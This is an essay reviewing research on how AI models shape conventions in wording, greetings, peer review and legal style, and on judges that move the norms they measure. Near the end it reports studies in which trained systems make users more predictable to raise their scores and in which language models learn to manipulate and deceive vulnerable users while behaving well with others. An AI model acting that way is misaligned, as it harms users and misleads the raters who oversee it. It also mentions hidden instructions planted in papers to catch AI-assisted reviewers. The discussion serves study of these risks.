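### How large a minority has to be

A committed minority, a group whose members use a new form whatever others do, can sometimes overturn a convention. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large that minority has to be. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two people saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't, then switched partners. Every group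 soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates, who always used the same alternative name.

In five of the groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and by the final round only 6% of the other members, on average, were using the new name. In the other five, confederates made up 25% or more, and most of the other members in each group adopted the new name. Where confederates made up 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

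In Centola and colleagues' model, 25% can be enough because people know only what they have seen. Each person chooses the name that would have worked best with the partners she remembers, and the participants behaved as if they remembered about a dozen. Someone who instead knew exactly what everyone was doing would gain by switching only if more than half her partners used the new name, since neither name was better than the other.

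If a quarter of a person's partners use the new name, it will be in the majority among her last twelve partners about 1.4% of the time. If only 15% use it, the chance falls to about 0.07%. Anyone who switches after seeing such a majority makes the next person slightly more likely to see one. If the minority using the new name is large enough, people switch to it faster than they switch back.

Centola and colleagues say that the 25% threshold is not universal. Their model predicts a lower threshold for people with shorter memories and a slightly higher one for people attached to the old convention. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) mentions later work in which the threshold also depends on how people meet, for instance in larger groups instead of pairs.

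Like a confederate, an AI model may keep producing the same greeting however many recipients dislike it, unless its developers change the model or its users ask for a different greeting. But its users aren't confederates, because they can edit the greeting or stop using the model. So if 25% of lawyers draft with AI, the profession hasn't necessarily reached the threshold that Centola and colleagues found.

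### Conventions among AI models

Some AI models now exchange messages with one another and can develop their own conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of the same model play a similar naming game, mostly in groups of 24. In the main experiment, two randomly chosen copies each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy's prompt included a record of its last five rounds but didn't mention that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, every copy was using the same letter by about round 15. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer.

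A group could have a bias that its members didn't show on their own. When the only choices were Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 with no history picked each letter about equally often. Yet groups of these copies settled on M in all 40 runs. The bias came from how they responded to past rounds. After a copy had tried each letter once and failed both times, it switched to its last partner's letter 85% of the time if that letter was M, but only 45% if it was Q. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the split was 26 runs to 14, which may be chance.

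A developer who tests only a model's first answers could therefore overlook a form that many copies would settle on together.

Ashery and colleagues then started groups that already agreed on one letter and added copies that always used the other. The table shows how many such copies it took to overturn the convention.

| Model | Group size | To replace M with Q | To replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|---|
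| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without any committed copies, while Llama 2 kept M until two thirds of the group opposed it. The 25% threshold found among people is therefore a poor guide to what a group of AI models will do. All four models are also old, and newer ones may have different thresholds.

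Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions arose spontaneously. They gave 14 models a description of the game and asked what it resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating the same move after a match as the best strategy. The copies might therefore have been reproducing what social scientists had written about such games. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues maintain that researchers can still study genuinely collective effects that depend on the model.

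The bias towards M supports the reply, since a textbook could teach a model that groups converge but not that they converge on M. The objection also matters less for predicting how AI will affect conventions, because a model that sticks to a successful form will help to spread it whether or not it learned to do so from a textbook.

### Groups of people and AI models

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed people with AI models in groups of 24, which neither experiment above did. Over 40 rounds, randomly paired members each described the same abstract shape in writing. They then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. The AI members were copies of one Qwen model.

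| AI members | Similarity of final descriptions, compared with human-only groups |
|---|---|
| 3 of 24 | 8% higher |
| 8 of 24 | 23% lower |
| 12 of 24 | 14.5% lower |
| 18 of 24 | about 4% higher |

A few AI members helped people agree, apparently because they adapted to the people's way of describing the shape. With eight or twelve AI members, neither side adapted fully to the other. With eighteen, the group agreed again, but mostly on the kind of description the AI members preferred. Groups with three AI members used words like "rabbit" and "sit", while groups with eighteen used words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

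Eight of 24 is more than Centola and colleagues' 25% threshold, yet the AI members produced disagreement instead of winning the group over. The two studies don't really conflict, because Chen and colleagues' groups had no convention to overturn and their AI members, unlike confederates, adapted to their partners. When the researchers prompted the eight AI members to stick to their own descriptions, agreement in the group fell by a further 9.6%.

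People were generally less willing to adopt a description from a partner they took to be an AI. In groups with eighteen AI members, this reluctance disappeared and even reversed, although people there agreed less with the final description. If this holds more widely, people will resist AI wording least where it is most common. But each of these groups had only six human members, and describing a shape to a stranger is very different from writing to a judge.

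### When AI models judge people's conduct

AI could also change how people behave by judging them. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) presented 21 models with 43,200 short scenarios in which one person either gave something up to help another or refused to help. Each scenario stated whether the second person had a good or bad reputation, and the models had to judge the first person as good or bad. Nearly all the models judged it good to help someone with a good reputation and bad to refuse. Their judgments differed when the second person had a bad reputation.

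To find out how such judgments might affect cooperation, Pires and colleagues simulated a population of 100 people who could repeatedly help one another. Each act of help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. People tended to copy successful strategies, and everyone adopted the verdicts of a single AI model. The table compares four rules for judging someone who meets a person with a bad reputation. The last column gives the share of encounters in which people helped.

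| Rule | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is | People helped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| Image score | good | bad | 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Most of the models fell between image score and simple standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Shunning does badly because anyone who meets a person with a bad reputation gets one too, however they treat that person, so bad reputations spread.

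These figures assume that everyone has the same view of each person's reputation. When people kept their own views, Llama 3.3's rule did worst of those compared, and cooperation almost vanished. Under stern judging, two people who disagree about whether Omar deserves help will also disagree about anyone who helps him, so one disagreement leads to others. Image score holds up better because it doesn't depend on Omar's reputation. A rule that works well with one shared AI judge could fail if people use several judges that disagree.

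Instructions can also have unexpected results. When Pires and colleagues told models that the goal was to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image score. Image score helps cooperation when people keep their own views of others' reputations, but when reputations are shared it produces less cooperation than simple standing.

The simulation shows what could happen if people fully adopted one AI model's judgments of who has behaved well, which Pires and colleagues acknowledge is a simplifying assumption. It doesn't show that people would do so. The effect would presumably be smaller if only some people consulted a model, or if they trusted its judgments only when they already agreed with them.

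### Written standards and unwritten ones

Whether AI text can change a standard also depends on who can change it. If the *Bluebook*'s editors move a comma in a new edition, anyone can look up when the rule changed. Until the editors change the rule, a misplaced comma is still a mistake, no matter how many AI-written briefs contain it.

AI text can still influence a written standard, but only through the editors who change it. They might drop a rule because so many briefs break it, or use a model to draft the next edition. If a manual has no rule for a new kind of source, lawyers may copy whatever form the models produce, and the editors may later print it as the rule.

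Greetings change as people copy one another, without anyone having the authority to change them, and usually no one can say when "Hi" became acceptable in a letter to a client. Someone who dislikes a new greeting has no editors to write to, as they would with a new rule in a manual, and can only keep using the old one. Liapis and Panagopoulos draw a related contrast between print and AI models. Print made language more uniform through dictionaries and other reference works with identifiable authors, while AI models might have a similar effect without anybody deciding what the standard should be.

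Many genres combine the two kinds of standard. A medical journal may require a results heading in each abstract without specifying how the first sentence under it should begin. If most authors draft their abstracts with the same few models, the usual wording of that sentence could change within a few years, while the heading stays until the editors vote to replace it.

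## Evidence that AI is changing conventions

Most of the evidence concerns how much text AI models have helped to write, because counting words in a million abstracts is easier than finding out what editors would correct. A few studies examine whether people choose the words that are unusually common in AI text when they have no AI help. There is least evidence on whether anyone now regards those words as the right ones, which is what a grader most needs to know.

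### How much text AI has touched

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed a method from studies of excess deaths in the pandemic. They took 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and projected how often each word would have appeared in 2024 if the trend of 2021 and 2022 had continued. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected. Nearly all the excess words of 2024 were matters of style, whereas those of the pandemic were nearly all about its subject, such as "covid" and "lockdown".

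Kobak and colleagues counted the abstracts that contained at least one of a group of such style words, and from this estimated that AI models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. The true share could be much higher, because their method misses AI-edited abstracts that contain none of these words.

Two members of the same team later tried to close this gap. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed 1.19 million full papers. Let *p* be the share of texts that would contain a certain word without AI, *q* the share that do contain it, and *β* the share that AI has touched. Even if every AI-touched text contained the word, *q* could not exceed (1 − *β*)*p* + *β*, so

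*β* ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", against a projected 33%. AI must therefore have touched at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of abstracts. Holzwarth and colleagues then searched for the group of words that gave the highest minimum share. If nearly every AI-touched text contains at least one word from the group, this minimum is close to the true share. Their result for December 2025 was 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers.

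One AI-edited paragraph is enough for a paper to count toward the 89%, so the figure is not the share of text that AI wrote. In random passages of 255 words, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

The calculation also treats every unexpected marker word as a trace of AI, although some authors may have picked up the words by reading. Suppose 60% of papers are projected to contain a marker word without AI, and 95.6% do. The formula then gives 89%. If changes in authors' own habits have raised the 60% to 80%, it gives 78%. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but authors' habits would have to have changed a great deal to make it small. A high figure also fits a publisher's survey from mid-2025, in which over 70% of researchers said they used AI to help them write.

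Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used another method to estimate how much AI-written text appears in peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. They had a model write reviews from the instructions given to human reviewers, and compared how often it used various adjectives with how often they appeared in reviews from before ChatGPT. They then used many adjectives together to calculate which mixture of the two best matched recent reviews. To take a single adjective as an example, if "commendable" appeared in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI sentences, a frequency of 2% in recent reviews would suggest that a quarter of their sentences came from AI.

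Models wrote or substantially modified an estimated 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline. The study found no significant sign of AI in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. The weakness of this method is that researchers have to guess which models and prompts people used. Holzwarth and colleagues mention two studies of this type that estimated 35% and 18% for the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024.

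More recent figures for peer review are higher but less reliable. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) reports an estimate that 21% of the 75,800 reviews at the ICLR 2026 conference were entirely AI-generated. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) attributes this figure to Pangram Labs, which makes detection software, and notes that the estimate has not been peer reviewed. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) points out that many reviews probably contain a person's judgments in prose that a model has polished. A detector that has to choose between "human" and "AI" will describe such reviews badly.

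*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the mixture method to text from outside science, written up to September 2024. It attributed to AI about 24% of the text in corporate press releases on one distribution service, nearly 14% in United Nations press releases, and about 18% in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The share in corporate press releases had hardly changed since late 2023, possibly because everyone who wanted to use AI already did, or because newer models were harder to detect.

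Liapis and Panagopoulos worry that people who never learned official style will depend most on what the models produce. In the complaints from areas where fewer people had degrees, AI accounted for 19.9% of the text, compared with 17.4% elsewhere. The difference is consistent with their worry, but it is small and concerns areas rather than the individuals who wrote the complaints.

Writing also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a conference on how people use computers. The median paper grew from 2,704 words in the 1980s to 10,973 in 2026, the passive voice became about half as common, and authors referred to themselves twice as often. Most of these changes were gradual and began long before ChatGPT.

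New subjects also change how often words are used. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that "enhance" became about three times as frequent in the scientific writing it studied, and "prompt" about nine times. The rise of "prompt" probably comes less from AI's style than from scientists writing about the prompts they give to models.

### Words people say without help

Hearing a word such as "delve" in unscripted conversation is better evidence that people have adopted it than seeing it in writing, because speakers have to come up with the word themselves, while written text may come straight from a model.

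*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) began as a study of academic talks. Its latest version covers 737,083 hours of podcasts, up to April 2026. The researchers kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking and a program trained on human ratings classified the speech as spontaneous.

To estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, the researchers compared each word it favours with a weighted mix of words it neither favours nor avoids. They chose the mix so that its frequency tracked the favoured word's frequency before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any gap between the two after the release is the estimated effect.

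In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its matched mix between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. It was about a third above in education and business podcasts and 7% below in sports podcasts. In a sample drawn without regard to category, it was only 9% above. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, though only 13 of these increases were clear. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the test with invented release dates well before the real one, these words showed no rise on average.

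This is good evidence that something changed around the time of ChatGPT's release and affected the use of words typical of ChatGPT. Some of the increase in "delve" may come from podcasters talking about the word itself, since researchers had publicised it as typical of ChatGPT in March and April 2024, and the period studied ends that May. This is much less likely for words such as "boast" and "meticulous", which also became more common and have stayed so.

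Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar but weaker pattern in 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts, mostly on science and technology. They compared episodes from 2019 to 2021 with episodes from 2023 to 2025. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common on a weighted average, while 87 synonyms rose by 3%, which was not statistically significant. Only five of the twenty words rose significantly, and two ("realm" and "crucial") fell significantly.

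"Delve" rose by 47%, close to Yakura and colleagues' figure, but that was roughly 50 uses instead of 30, which could be chance. One of the significant increases was in "align", which people now often use to talk about making AI follow human values. Anderson and colleagues took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast for the two periods, but Lex Fridman's long interview show supplied about a fifth of the words in the earlier period and nearly a third in the later one. His guests' vocabulary therefore counts for more in the later figures.

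Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the increase. Many of the words were already becoming more common before 2022, so the models may have sped up an existing trend. They also note that use of these words rose much more sharply in scientific writing than in speech, which suggests that most of the written increase came directly from the models.

An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows more clearly that a chatbot can change the words people choose. They had 496 people play a game in which a chatbot described pictures and the player picked out the right one. The chatbot always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup", and the researchers randomly chose which one each player saw. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud for an imaginary human partner. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative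 23%. Only 15 players noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

Because the researchers assigned the words at random, the players' earlier habits can't explain the result. But people pick up words from human partners to about the same extent. The experiment lasted one session, so it doesn't show whether the players were still saying "mug" a week later.

### Indian writers with American suggestions

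A model that follows one community's conventions may spread them to others. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 people from India and 58 from the United States. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly chosen writers from each country received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them with a single key.

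The suggestions improved the Americans' writing efficiency more than the Indians'. They also made the Indians' texts more like the Americans' in content and style. Some of the Indians' descriptions of their own food and festivals came to read as if written for a Western outsider.

The email differs from the other three tasks because it has to suit the boss who receives it. If an Indian manager expects more deference or more about the family than an American one, an American-style suggestion could make the email worse by the standard that applies to it. Agarwal and colleagues measured how similar the texts were, so their finding doesn't show whether Indian managers would have minded.

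The writers also had the suggestions in front of them, so the study can't show that they would write this way without them. A small sample of people who do online tasks in English may not reflect how Indians write at work either.

Published papers show convergence on a larger scale. Before 2023, Holzwarth and colleagues' marker words were much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers than in papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025, they were almost as common. An estimated 72% of papers from the first group and 37% from the second were AI-touched, so much of the convergence probably comes from the models themselves. Researchers whose reviewers used to complain about their English may welcome the change.

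### After "delve" became a giveaway

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that some of the words AI favours spread at first but soon declined. They counted words in the abstracts of 1.29 million scientific papers posted online between 2018 and 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and several similar words became much more common after ChatGPT's release but began to decline in April 2024, just after other researchers had named them as signs of AI text. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, continued to rise.

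Geng and Trotta think that authors still used AI but removed the words that might give them away. "Significant" was already common in scientific writing, so it doesn't arouse suspicion. A rival explanation is that the models changed rather than the authors, since OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began too early for GPT-4o to have caused it. The timing supports their explanation of how the decline began, but later models may well have prolonged it. According to Yakura and colleagues, later GPT versions tend to remove "delve" from texts they edit.

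The two explanations can also be compared using data on speech. If people had only stopped meeting "delve" in AI text, one would expect its use in conversation to return to its old level. In Yakura and colleagues' sample drawn without regard to category, it fell to 35% below its matched mix, although the confidence interval runs from 57% to 7% below. People may be avoiding a word they now associate with chatbots. This is not conclusive, because later models use "delve" even less than people used to, and their users may be copying that too.

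The reversal also makes AI use harder to measure. A researcher who tracked only "delve" would conclude that AI use had fallen since 2024, but Holzwarth and colleagues' larger set of words shows that it rose steeply. Geng and Trotta therefore recommend tracking common words, including ones that AI uses less than people do, such as "is" and "are", which have become rarer in abstracts.

### Whether readers count the forms as correct

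A change in word frequency doesn't show a change in what counts as correct, and none of the word counts above measured what readers would correct. If "additionally" appears in twice as many abstracts, an editor has no more reason to strike out "also". Liapis and Panagopoulos likewise describe findings of this kind as evidence about who or what takes part in producing text. At the end of Yakura and colleagues' experiment, players had to choose between two synonyms for a picture, such as "mug" and "cup". They chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time, but both words were acceptable throughout.

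Writers' avoidance of "delve" may be the best hint that standards have moved, although against a form associated with AI rather than in favour of one. But the word counts don't show whether editors and teachers object to the word or writers only fear that they will.

A large experiment at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with 24,661 submitted papers, comes closer to measuring readers' verdicts. Kim, Deng and colleagues worked with the organisers and reported the results in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). Some reviewers could not use AI at all. Others could use it to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. For part of the conference, the organisers assigned papers and reviewers to these policies at random.

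The senior researchers who oversaw the process rated reviews written under the permissive policy 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. These reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer, which explains part of the difference. Papers received almost the same scores under both policies, and the conference accepted 27.0% of them under one and 26.5% under the other.

Readers rated reviews written under the policy that allowed AI no lower than those written under the ban, and at most slightly higher. The result is weak evidence about AI's wording in particular. Allowing AI may help reviewers understand a difficult proof as well as polish their sentences, and many reviewers under the ban used AI anyway, which would shrink any difference.

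Kim and colleagues also surveyed 1,486 reviewers and organisers after the conference. Most favoured using AI to polish a review but were more doubtful about using it to judge a paper's strengths and weaknesses. These were views on the practice, and someone can think it proper for a colleague to polish her review with AI and still find the result wordy.

A researcher could test whether standards are changing by asking new editors every year which of two differently worded abstracts they would correct, and checking whether their choices increasingly favour the wording that models tend to use.

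### Rules that institutions have written

Institutions have changed some standards because of AI, and these changes are easier to date. The *Bluebook*'s 2025 edition added a rule for citing AI-generated content. A writer who cites a chatbot's answer must save a copy and give details such as the model, the prompt and the date. Lawyers previously had no settled form for such a citation. Now a citation that leaves out the prompt is incorrect, even though few lawyers have ever needed to cite a chatbot.

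Other manuals have different rules for citing AI-generated text. American Psychological Association style names the company that developed the model as the author, while the Modern Language Association advises against naming the AI tool as an author and starts the entry with a description of the prompt. Either form lets a reader see where the text came from, so the choice between them is largely conventional. In all these cases, editors chose and published a rule because AI gave them a reason to write one. The rules did not come from AI output spreading until people took it as the standard.

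ICML changed its policies almost as deliberately. The conference prohibited reviewers from using AI in 2025, surveyed them that November, and offered both a ban and a permissive policy in 2026. Authors insisted on the ban for 29.4% of the main papers. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive policy, and the rest were content with either.

Many reviewers then broke their assigned rules. In the survey, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one prohibited use. Results from Pangram's detector suggested a higher rate of violations, with only 52.2% of the reviews under the ban classified as human-written. Reviewers may be reluctant to admit breaking a rule, even anonymously, but detectors also make mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite research in which detectors often classified human-written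 reviews as AI-written when AI had only been used to polish them.

The ban remained in force despite these breaches. The organisers hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who fed the papers to a model, and rejected papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the rules. But some reviewers told Kim and colleagues they were unsure which uses the ban covered, and many respondents doubted that anyone could enforce it. If the next organisers drop the ban for that reason, they will have changed a written standard because so many people ignored it.

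Courts could give AI output a more direct influence. Kevin Newsom, of the federal appeals court in Atlanta, was the judge who asked a model about "landscaping" in the trampoline case. Later in 2024, he considered *United States v. Deleon*, in which a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him. Newsom asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" ordinarily means. The answers varied in wording but had a common core, and he thought this variation resembled how ordinary people would answer.

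Repeating a question shows how stable a model's answer is, but a stable answer can still be wrong about how people use a phrase. Stability also doesn't show that ordinary usage should settle the case. The models answered in 2024, but a court may need to know what a phrase meant when the legislature adopted it.

Newsom wrote about the models in separate opinions that do not bind other courts, so his experiments did not change the legal meaning of either phrase. If a court relied on a model's answer in a binding decision, later judges would have to follow the decision even if the model had misdescribed ordinary usage. The legal meaning of "landscaping" could then change while gardeners and their customers kept using the word as before.

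## Grading against a standard that the graded system can move

Suppose an AI model opens a formal letter with "Hi Judge Alvarez" in 2026, when judges regard that greeting as a mistake. By 2036 judges accept it, partly because models have written so many letters that way. A grader who wants to know whether the model did its job should use the 2026 standard, since Judge Alvarez read the letter that year and found it rude. A clerk who wants to copy the letter in 2036 needs the 2036 standard.

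A new rule changes the status of an old case only if the rule is retroactive. In September 2020, the British government changed the law of wills in England and Wales so that witnesses could watch a signing by video link, and it backdated the change to 31 January. A will signed in April while two neighbours watched on a screen was doubtfully valid until the September change made it valid. Conventions for greetings can't be changed retroactively in this way, because nobody has the authority to do it.

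Developers often reuse old ratings, so they should record the date of each rating. If a model scores worse in 2030 against ratings from 2026, it may have become worse at following the convention, or the convention may have changed. Asking people in 2030 to rate the same letters again would show which happened.

A letter can meet the standard of 2036 even if the change in the standard was unwelcome or illegitimate. The change was unwelcome if people were better off with the old greeting, and illegitimate if it came about in a way they had good reason to reject. A change can have one of these faults without the other, since a dictator could impose a clearer citation format and lawyers could freely adopt a confusing one. Someone who objects to how "Hi" became acceptable can campaign against it, but she would be wrong to tell a clerk in 2036 that judges will mind it.

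### Is change through AI like any other change?

Communities seldom decide to change their conventions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes several ordinary ways norms change. Younger people with different views replace older ones, and people adjust to what they think others believe. An unpopular norm, like the one about thank-you notes, can also collapse quickly once people notice that breaking it no longer brings much of a penalty. New communication technologies have long contributed to these changes too. On this view, judges who accept "Hi" in 2036 accept it as fully as earlier judges accepted "Dear", wherever they first read it. Similarly, the spelling "ghost" is correct even though its "h" probably came from typesetters trained in Flanders who worked for England's first printer.

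Liapis and Panagopoulos grant that print, dictionaries and search engines also changed language. They think generative AI differs partly because so many people use the same few models, and partly because the models offer wording while people are still working out what to say. Once a writer adopts a phrase, readers judge it as hers, which Liapis and Panagopoulos call "provenance laundering". People normally protect themselves from bad influence by considering the source, but they can't do that when they can no longer see it.

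They also worry that a community could lose some of its range of expression even if each person had good reason to accept each suggestion. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports simulations in which feedback between people and models reduces the diversity of beliefs and values. It also reports that conceptual diversity fell in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and that these drops coincided with new model versions, though it claims only partial support for its hypothesis.

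The typesetters' case shows that a change isn't illegitimate just because a few people caused it and everybody forgot that they did. But nobody was grading the typesetters by the spelling they helped to establish, whereas a developer whose model's greetings become the convention gets better scores without improving the model. That is a good reason to monitor such changes, though it doesn't make the new greeting wrong.

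### Models that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, described this kind of feedback mathematically. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. An AI judge's estimate of a convention is performative if developers train models on the judge's scores and the models' text then changes the convention.

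Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that the world produces once people use that model. The model's performative risk is its average error on those data:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* from D(θ),

where ℓ measures the error on one case. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produced, so retraining on those data gives the same model again.

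Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to illustrate the difference between a stable model and an optimal one. Suppose, for example, that a model predicts a 0.5 + θ chance of heads, and publishing that prediction makes the real chance 0.7 + 0.2θ. If θ is 0.25, the prediction and the real chance are both 75%, so the model is stable. If θ is one third, the model predicts 83% but the real chance is only 77%. Yet this second model is the optimal one. Its average squared error is lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because the coin has become more predictable.

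"Optimal" here means only that the error is as low as possible. An AI judge could achieve a low error by making people's letters more alike and therefore easier to grade. A developer who compares a stable judge with current letters also finds nothing to correct, so the judge's influence can go unnoticed. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. To find out what the judge has changed, the developer has to estimate what people would have written under a different judge.

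Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if small changes in the model have sufficiently small effects on the data and the error function has a suitable shape. Under related conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) applied the framework to language models that learn from data their own use has shaped.

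Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about cases where the model has a strong influence. He assumes that an outcome has two parts, one that doesn't depend on the model and one that follows its predictions. If clicks on a video depend 90% on where the platform displays it and only 10% on its quality, repeated retraining will still eventually rank videos by quality, provided the developer limits the size of the predictions. A video may have a quality that doesn't depend on the platform, but the closest equivalent for a greeting is the habits that people form without AI, which can change.

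### A small error that moves a norm a long way

An invented example shows what can happen if retraining has a constant bias. Suppose the tone of lawyers' letters runs from 0 (stiff) to 1 (chatty), and lawyers expect 0.30. An AI judge rewards letters close to its own standard, models learn to write at that standard, and lawyers get used to what they read. In each round, the norm becomes

0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × the judge's standard.

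The 0.1 represents habits that lawyers keep regardless of what the models write. Before each round, the developer surveys lawyers and retrains the judge on the current norm, but the judge's standard is always 0.05 too high.

| Rounds completed | Norm | Judge's standard | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.345 | 0.395 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
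| Eventually | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The judge settles at 0.80 and the norm at 0.75, because 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.75. The norm has moved from 0.30 to 0.75, nine times the measured error of 0.05, but a developer who tracks only the error sees no change.

More generally, if the judge's standard has weight *w* in the new norm and its bias is *b*, the norm eventually moves by *wb*/(1 − *w*). With a weight of 0.5, it would move by only 0.05 in total. With a weight of 1, it would rise by 0.05 every round until it reached the top of the scale after 14 rounds.

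Without the bias, the norm would have stayed at 0.30. If the developer removed the bias after the norm had reached 0.75, the norm would drift back towards 0.30, covering half the remaining distance about every seven rounds. This is a small example of Hardt's result. But the drift back depends on lawyers keeping their old habits. If a new generation has learned to write at 0.75, the norm will stay there even with an unbiased judge.

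The example differs from the usual illustration of Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once people aim at it. Here the judge still tracks the norm closely because the norm changes to match the judge. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise warns against equating performative prediction with Goodhart's law.

### When training rewards a shift

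In the example, the bias is an accident and the judge gains nothing from moving the norm. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies cases in which a system scores better if it changes the people or data it deals with. A program that predicts which news stories people will click can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable, for instance by driving away those with unusual interests. Krueger and colleagues don't think all such shifts are bad. A collision alarm, for example, changes crash data by preventing crashes.

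In a simple test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so it should predict zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes easier to predict in the next step. Programs trained in the ordinary way passed the test. Many failed when the researchers trained several side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, because this favoured programs whose earlier wrong predictions had made later ones easier.

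Krueger and colleagues then tried moving the programs between copies of the task, so that a program that changed one copy would not benefit from the change. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news service.

A developer of writing assistants could create a similar incentive without meaning to. If she keeps whichever version users rate highest after six months, she may select one that has accustomed them to its style. Krueger and colleagues' experiments make this plausible but did not involve real users or conventions. The size of the firm would also matter. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that firms whose predictions strongly affect people can steer them towards more profitable outcomes.

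A system can also get better scores by misleading its raters, without changing the convention. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the others, so a check of typical conversations could miss the problem. If a model flatters a rater into approving "Hey Judge", a developer can discover the mistake by asking other judges, unless judges in general have come to accept the phrase, in which case it is no longer a mistake.

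### What remedies preserve and cost

The developer in the example could keep the lawyers' original answers and compare every later judge with them. The gap would grow from 0.05 to 0.50, so she would notice the drift. Standards fixed at a past date allow this comparison, but they are risky training targets because conventions change. English law firms used to open letters to each other with "Dear Sirs", and many have dropped it because it ignores the women who work there. A judge that still followed letters from 1990 would reward the old greeting.

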